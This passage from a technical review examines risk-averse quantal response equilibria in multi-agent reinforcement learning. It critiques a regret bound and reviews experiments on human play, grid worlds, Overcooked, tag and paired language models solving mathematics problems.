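where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The factor L_env measures how much the environment step can enlarge an error in the next values. It is 1 for every convex risk measure. The bonus has a scale b of about B·d·√H, and the remaining uncertainty along the path of play adds up to about H√(dK) over K episodes. Their product gives the first term. With entropy as the regulariser and rewards between 0 and 1, B is H(1 + ε log m_max), with ε the weight on the noise term. Noisier play therefore loosens the bound.

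The second term combines three approximation errors: ε_env in the environment's risk-adjusted value, ε_pol in the opponents' risk-adjusted value, and ε_eq in the equilibrium calculation. It grows in proportion to K, so more episodes do not reduce its average per episode. With 50 rounds and an error of 0.01 from each source, the average regret could stay at 1.5 per episode however long the players learn.

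For a KL opponent penalty and an entropy regulariser, Gonzales and colleagues bound ε_eq by a constant times B√(Δ/τ), where τ is the smallest τ_i and Δ measures how far the solver is from an exact solution. A more cautious player can thus use a less accurate solver. With no-regret learning, Δ falls as 1/√T after T steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. However, Mazumdar and colleagues' proof of equilibrium collapse fails for this pair of penalty and regulariser, so no-regret learning may not find an RQE.

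The linear features do not remove the curse by themselves, because in a game without special structure d has to equal S·M, one feature for each state and joint action. With 100 states and 25 joint actions, d is 2,500 and d³ is about 16 billion.

An environment penalty can also conflict with the claim that Q is linear in the features. Suppose one joint action always leads to a state worth 5 and another always leads to a state worth 0. A third has the average of their features, so it leads to each state half the time. If Q were linear, the third action would be worth 2.5, but a KL penalty with β = 0.5 makes it worth 1.23. Gonzales and colleagues make a separate assumption that the equilibrium's Q-function is linear, but their least-squares argument requires linearity for every policy the algorithm tries. A total variation penalty avoids this problem because its risk-adjusted value is linear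 in the transition probabilities.

But the problem in the cave example returns with total variation. If 1/β is 0.1, the adversary moves all the probability to the cave for a penalty of 0.1, so the first round is worth 0.6 with the right action in the cave and 0.1 with the wrong one. Even if all three approximation errors are zero and the players are almost noiseless, the regret grows in proportion to K, which contradicts the bound. The proof outline averages future losses over the nominal next states, where the players collect data, but the adversary's distribution determines the weight of those losses.

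With a KL penalty, the adversary cannot reach the cave, but it can still make a rare next state up to exp(βB) times as likely. Under the opponent penalty, rarely used actions can likewise become up to exp(τB) times as likely. A valid bound would have to account for this mismatch, perhaps through a coverage factor such as C.

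## Experiments with human play data and trained agents

Researchers have compared risk-averse equilibria with records of human play and used these equilibria to train agents in simulated environments. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments with trained agents. The table lists the penalties used in each experiment.

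| Experiment | Opponent penalty | Environment penalty | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazumdar and colleagues, human play | Yes | None, since the games have no transitions | τ_i and ε_i, fitted to each game |
| Mazumdar and colleagues, cliff walk | Yes | Yes, tied to the same τ_i | τ_i and ε_i |
| Gonzales and colleagues, stag hunt and Overcooked | Yes | Strength not reported | τ_i |
| Zhang and Mazumdar, inspection, cooperation and tag | Yes | Left out | τ_i, or risk aversion on and off |
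| Qu and colleagues, collaboration | Yes | Left out | τ_i and ε_i, separately |

None of these experiments varies the environment penalty while holding the opponent penalty fixed, so none separates their effects.

### Human play in thirteen games

Mazumdar and colleagues ask whether parameters that make an equilibrium easy to compute can also describe how people play. They use 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments, each with two actions per player. In one, from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, the row player chooses between an action that pays 200 or 160 and one that pays 370 or 10. For every game, Mazumdar and colleagues find values of τ_1, τ_2, ε_1 and ε_2 in the tractable region whose RQE matches people's average play to within 1%.

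The match is less impressive than it sounds, because four parameters have to reproduce only two numbers per game, the frequency of one action for each player. Here is the third game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 8, 6 | 0, 14 |
| **Down** | 7, 7 | 10, 4 |

As a made-up example, suppose people choose up 20% of the time and left 80% of the time. Down is then worth 7.6 to the row player and up is worth 6.4, a difference of 1.2. With a log-barrier, a risk-neutral row player chooses down 80% of the time if ε_1 = 0.32. Left is worth 0.8 more than right to the column player, so ε_2 = 0.21 gives the 80% frequency of left. Two noise parameters therefore reproduce the data exactly without any risk aversion. The same method works whenever each player more often chooses the action with the higher expected payoff.

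With risk aversion, many other parameter values fit equally well. One exact fit with a KL penalty has τ_1 = 0.5, ε_1 = 0.154, τ_2 = 20 and ε_2 = 0.8. The product of the four is about 1.2, so this fit lies in the tractable region, where the product is at least 1. Raising τ_2 to 200 increases the product to about 12 without changing the predicted frequencies, so the data hardly determine where in the region a game belongs. Mazumdar and colleagues have shown that the region is wide enough to contain human-like play, but not that people's risk aversion and noise actually lie there.

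They also write that risk-averse equilibria capture human data better than risk-neutral ones, but they do not report a risk-neutral fit for comparison. Their solver's strategies also vary by about 2% between runs, which is more than the 1% accuracy of the match.

Their collection of games would allow a stricter test. Games 7 to 12 repeat games 1 to 6 with a constant added to the row player's payoffs in the right column and to the column player's payoffs in the top row (apart from one entry that looks like a misprint). Neither constant changes the payoff difference between a player's two actions, so risk-neutral players with the same noise should play both games of a pair identically.

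Risk-averse players should play the two games in a pair differently. In game 9, which adds 3 to the payoffs of game 3, the row player has more to lose if the column player chooses left. With the parameters above and a column player who still chooses left 80% of the time, the row player's best response rises from 20% to about 40%. Mazumdar and colleagues choose parameters for each game separately. One could instead fit them to the first game of each pair and predict play in the second.

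### Two agents beside a cliff

The only experiment that definitely uses both penalties is a grid world by Mazumdar and colleagues. Two agents move toward separate goals on a 6×6 grid that includes cliff squares. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal, −2 for falling off the cliff and 0 for an ordinary step. An agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.9, or 0.5 when the two agents are within one square of each other. Each episode lasts 200 rounds. Both penalties are KL divergences, and the regulariser is a log-barrier. The agents are given the transition probabilities, so they can use the backward calculation.

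Mazumdar and colleagues show the resulting paths for two parameter settings. In the more cautious setting, agent 1 takes a longer route away from the cliff, and agent 2 keeps out of agent 1's way and never reaches its goal. In the less cautious setting, both agents reach their goals along a riskier shared route, with agent 1 waiting in a corner until agent 2 has passed.

This shows that the parameters can change behaviour in the expected direction, but Mazumdar and colleagues don't compare the results with those of risk-neutral agents or another algorithm. They describe the paths without reporting how often agents fall or how much they earn, so one can't tell whether the detours are worth taking.

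The experiment also can't show which penalty keeps the agents apart, because τ_i sets the strength of both. Suppose a step beside the cliff has one dangerous direction and a failed move goes in each of the three unintended directions with equal probability. The chance of falling is then 1/30 when the agents are far apart and 1/6 when they are close, for an expected loss of 0.07 or 0.33. An environment penalty with β = 1 raises these losses to 0.19 and 0.73. Being close to the other agent then adds 0.53 to the loss per step instead of 0.27, so the environment penalty alone gives an agent a reason to stay away. The opponent penalty also gives it a reason, because its adversary can make the other agent more likely to approach. Running the same grid with each penalty switched on and off separately would distinguish the two effects.

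In a second version, Mazumdar and colleagues replace the environment's KL penalty with one based on the ℓ1 distance, and the agents become less wary of the cliff in the horizontal direction. But this version also changes the rewards and the episode length. Falling now loses 100, reaching the goal earns 20, an episode lasts 100 rounds, and there is a new small loss for each step. The different behaviour may therefore be due entirely to these changes rather than to the choice of divergence.

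### Partners who change their behaviour

Gonzales and colleagues test whether cautious agents cope better when a partner behaves differently than in training. They train agents with their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, and compare them with two baselines that also use optimistic learning with linear features. QRE-OVI has noisy but risk-neutral players, and NQ-OVI computes a Nash equilibrium in every state.

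In their experiments, they describe a low τ as more risk-averse, which is the reverse of their theory. The results make sense if the experimental τ multiplies the divergence instead of dividing it, which would make it the reciprocal of the τ used here. After conversion, the tested values run from 1 to 200, and larger values again mean more caution.

The first environment is a stag hunt on a 9×9 grid. Stags are in the corners and hares are close to where the agents start. An agent picks up a resource by walking over it. When the agents meet, they receive the payoffs of the one-day stag hunt if both are carrying a resource and at least one chooses to interact. Both agents then return to a starting point, so they can meet several times in an episode of 75 rounds.

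After 5,000 episodes of training together, agents with τ of 2 or less hunt stag and earn a team return of about 60. Agents with τ of 20 or more hunt hare and earn about 20. Both baselines also learn to hunt stag, but their returns fall between these two values. Two stags are worth twice as much as two hares, so the threefold difference in return suggests that the cautious agents also complete fewer exchanges, even though hares are closer.

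Gonzales and colleagues then disturb one agent. In each round, it performs a fixed action, such as always moving in the same direction, with probability δ, and otherwise follows its trained policy. They report the fraction of its undisturbed return that the other agent keeps. The cautious hare hunters keep most of theirs at every level of disturbance, while the stag hunters' returns fall sharply. But because each agent is compared only with its own undisturbed return, this measure favours agents whose undisturbed return is low. A stag hunter that loses half its return still earns more than a hare hunter that loses nothing, and the two are equal only when the stag hunter loses two thirds.

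The second environment, Overcooked, is a better test because cautious agents do not start so far behind. Two agents share a small kitchen, where they cook three onions into soup, plate it and deliver it. When agents play with their training partners, all versions of RQRE-OVI and QRE-OVI reach similar returns, while NQ-OVI learns more slowly and ends with a lower return. When the partner deviates 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents keep 60–80% of their return, while the two baselines and the least cautious RQRE-OVI agents keep less than 40%. QRE-OVI has noise but no risk aversion, so this comparison suggests that the moderately cautious agents keep more of their return because of their caution, and not because of noise alone.

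Gonzales and colleagues attribute NQ-OVI's lower return in training to inconsistent choices among several Nash equilibria, and say that RQRE-OVI avoids this problem because its equilibrium is unique. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because both RQRE-OVI and QRE-OVI use the entropy regulariser with little noise, and the logit rule had three equilibria in the earlier stag hunt even with much more noise.

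The last test pairs RQRE-OVI agents with NQ-OVI agents that they did not train with. The RQRE-OVI agent earns at least as much as its partner in nearly all pairings, and two to three times as much at moderate levels of caution. Its advantage is largest at τ = 100. Both agents receive the same reward for delivering a soup, so any gap between them must come from the additional rewards for tasks such as placing an onion or picking up a plate. A larger share of these rewards means that the cautious agent does more of the work, but does not by itself mean that the pair delivers more soup.

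All of these results come from one training run per setting. Gonzales and colleagues average over 200 test episodes, which reduces the randomness from testing but not from training. A second run might end at a different equilibrium, particularly in a game such as the stag hunt.

### More consistent training

Zhang and Mazumdar use the opponent penalty for a different purpose, which is to make learning more stable. Their first experiment is an inspection game with the following payoffs, the inspected player's first:

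| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | 5, −5 |
| **Comply** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players follow their own payoff gradients without regularisation, their strategies do not converge. With a KL penalty, a log-barrier and ε = 0.2, the strategies converge, and do so faster as τ increases. Since ε stays fixed, the speedup comes from the opponent penalty.

Zhang and Mazumdar also report that greater caution leads to more compliance and less inspection. The printed payoffs support the claim about compliance but not the one about inspection. At the RQE for ε = 0.2, the probability of defection falls from 56% without risk aversion to 8% at τ = 1, but the probability of inspection rises from 38% to 83%. The inspector's worst outcome is an undetected defection, so a cautious inspector has good reason to inspect. The paper's text gives different payoffs, in which a detected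 defector loses 5 and an undetected one gains 3, so Zhang and Mazumdar may not have used the printed table.

The other two experiments use neural networks. In a grid world, each agent can cooperate for a medium reward or defect, which brings a high reward if the other agent cooperates and nothing if both defect. Over ten training runs, risk-averse agents learn faster and more consistently than risk-neutral ones, some of which never settle. MAPPO and MADDPG, two standard methods for training several agents, are also unstable over five runs each.

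In the third experiment, a game of tag, two chasers learn to catch a runner with a fixed policy. The table gives the final rewards over five runs.

| Method | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.74 | 2.65 |
| MAPPO | 35.50 | 4.91 |
| MADDPG | 30.20 | 9.53 |

The risk-averse method's lead of 1.24 over MAPPO is half the standard error of the difference (about 2.5), so the two may be equally good. With five runs each, the difference in their spreads could also be chance. The difference between the risk-averse method's spread and MADDPG's is much clearer. Zhang and Mazumdar report that risk-neutral training with their method reaches a similar final reward but varies more between runs.

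Some of these settings fall outside the uniqueness and contraction theorems, so the results suggest that the method can work in cases its proofs do not cover. The experiments do not test how trained agents respond to new partners.

### How caution can encourage effort

Qu and colleagues study games in which players share a reward but each player's effort is deducted from their own payoff. They argue that an opponent penalty helps even if nobody deviates, because a player who worries that a partner may do less has a reason to do more.

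In their example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away, with forces a_1 and a_2. Robot i receives

−½(a_1 + a_2 − 1)² − ½a_i²,

where the first term is the shared reward and the second is the cost of its own effort. At the Nash equilibrium each robot pushes with force 1/3, so the object stops a third of a unit short. With a KL opponent penalty and an entropy regulariser, each robot's force follows a normal distribution with variance ε/2 and mean

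1/(3 − τε/2), provided τε is below 2.

At τε = 1, the mean force is 0.4, which is also the best common force for the two robots. Each robot's adversary makes the partner appear to push with an average force of only 0.2, and the robot compensates by pushing harder. The adversary can do this only because the partner's force is random, which is why τ appears only in the product τε.

Qu and colleagues prove more generally that the expected shared reward rises with τ in games of this quadratic form, until the adversary becomes too strong for the equilibrium to exist. They call this a "free-lunch" theorem, but the shared reward leaves out the penalty for effort. In the example, the part of a robot's payoff that depends on the mean forces improves from −0.111 at the Nash equilibrium to −0.100 at τε = 1. It then declines, falling below the Nash level once τε exceeds about 1.71.

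The random forces that make this gain possible also lower each robot's expected payoff by 0.75ε. In the case that Qu and colleagues plot, ε is 1, so the noise lowers the payoff by 0.75, while caution raises it by at most 0.011. The robots do better than at the noiseless Nash equilibrium only if ε is below about 0.015, which requires a τ of about 67 or more to keep τε at 1. For a designer who already adds noise to help agents explore, the more relevant comparison is with equally noisy but risk-neutral agents, and caution does raise the payoff relative to theirs.

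Their second theorem concerns free-riding, which they measure by the difference between two players' expected effort costs. In a symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions, no RQE has a difference greater than δ once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and the noise. A free-rider depends on its partner's effort and would lose a lot if the partner stopped, so a cautious player contributes some effort as insurance.

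Suppose both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4. With ε = 0.2 and no risk aversion, the game has one equilibrium in which each player works 56% of the time, and two in which one player works 88% of the time and the other 20%. As τ rises, the two lopsided equilibria move closer together, and at about τ = 0.83 they merge with the symmetric one, in which each player now works 60% of the time.

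### Training against an imagined partner

To use this idea in larger games, Qu and colleagues modify independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps. In their version, SRPO, each agent trains with its imagined adversary instead of its real partner. The KL penalty keeps the adversary close to the partner's current policy, so it does not sabotage the agent in arbitrary ways. SRPO uses the same number of interactions with the environment as IPPO but takes about twice as long to train.

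They prove that a simple gradient version of the method converges in two-player matrix games if 4ε_1τ_2f and 4ε_2τ_1f both exceed 1, where f is a lower bound on the probability of every action. Their experiments with five actions and ετ = 1 cannot meet this condition, because f is at most 0.2 and 4ετf is therefore at most 0.8. As in Zhang and Mazumdar's experiments, the evidence for the method has to come from the results rather than the proof.

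The main test is cross-play, in which Qu and colleagues train many pairs of agents separately and then combine agents from different pairs. In a simplified Overcooked kitchen on a 5×5 grid, the agents share 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for delivering it, but each loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learns to stand still while the other does the work. Such a pair does well together, but two free-riders from different runs deliver almost nothing. In the SRPO runs, with τ = 10, both agents contribute. They score higher than the IPPO agents in training and maintain their performance with unfamiliar partners.

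Changing the parameters separately supports the explanation. Free-riding persists for small τ and disappears for large τ, as would be expected from the theorem. Increasing only the entropy term does not reliably produce cooperation in Overcooked or tag, although earlier work found that it helps in the card game Hanabi. Qu and colleagues also test fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied set of earlier partners. With 30 partners, the agent still learns to free-ride, probably because the partners were too similar.

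The results in other environments depend less on the theory:

- **Tag:** SRPO chasers do slightly worse than IPPO chasers in training, but much better with unfamiliar teammates or against a new runner. Each method has 30 runs.
- **Warehouse robots:** Agents train in groups of four and also work in groups of ten. SRPO matches IPPO with four robots and delivers more with ten, where IPPO robots often collide. Each method has ten runs.
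- **Hanabi:** Both methods lose performance with unfamiliar partners, but SRPO loses less. Here τ is only 0.01, compared with 10 or 20 elsewhere.

Qu and colleagues train small language models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model answers on its own and then revises its answer twice after reading its partner's reasoning. In all six pairings of different-sized models paired for the first time, SRPO raises the share of problems that both models finish correctly, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain is from 71.0% to 84.8%. With an untrained Llama model as partner, the trained model's own accuracy rises by 1.7 to 8.5 points.

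When exactly one of the two models is right after the first round, debates between SRPO models also end more often with both correct and less often with both wrong. Training with a misleading partner seems to make a model less likely to give up a correct answer. However, each model had only one training run per method, so the reported confidence intervals cover variation in testing but not in training. The entropy weight was also zero, so none of the convergence results for RQE apply to this experiment.
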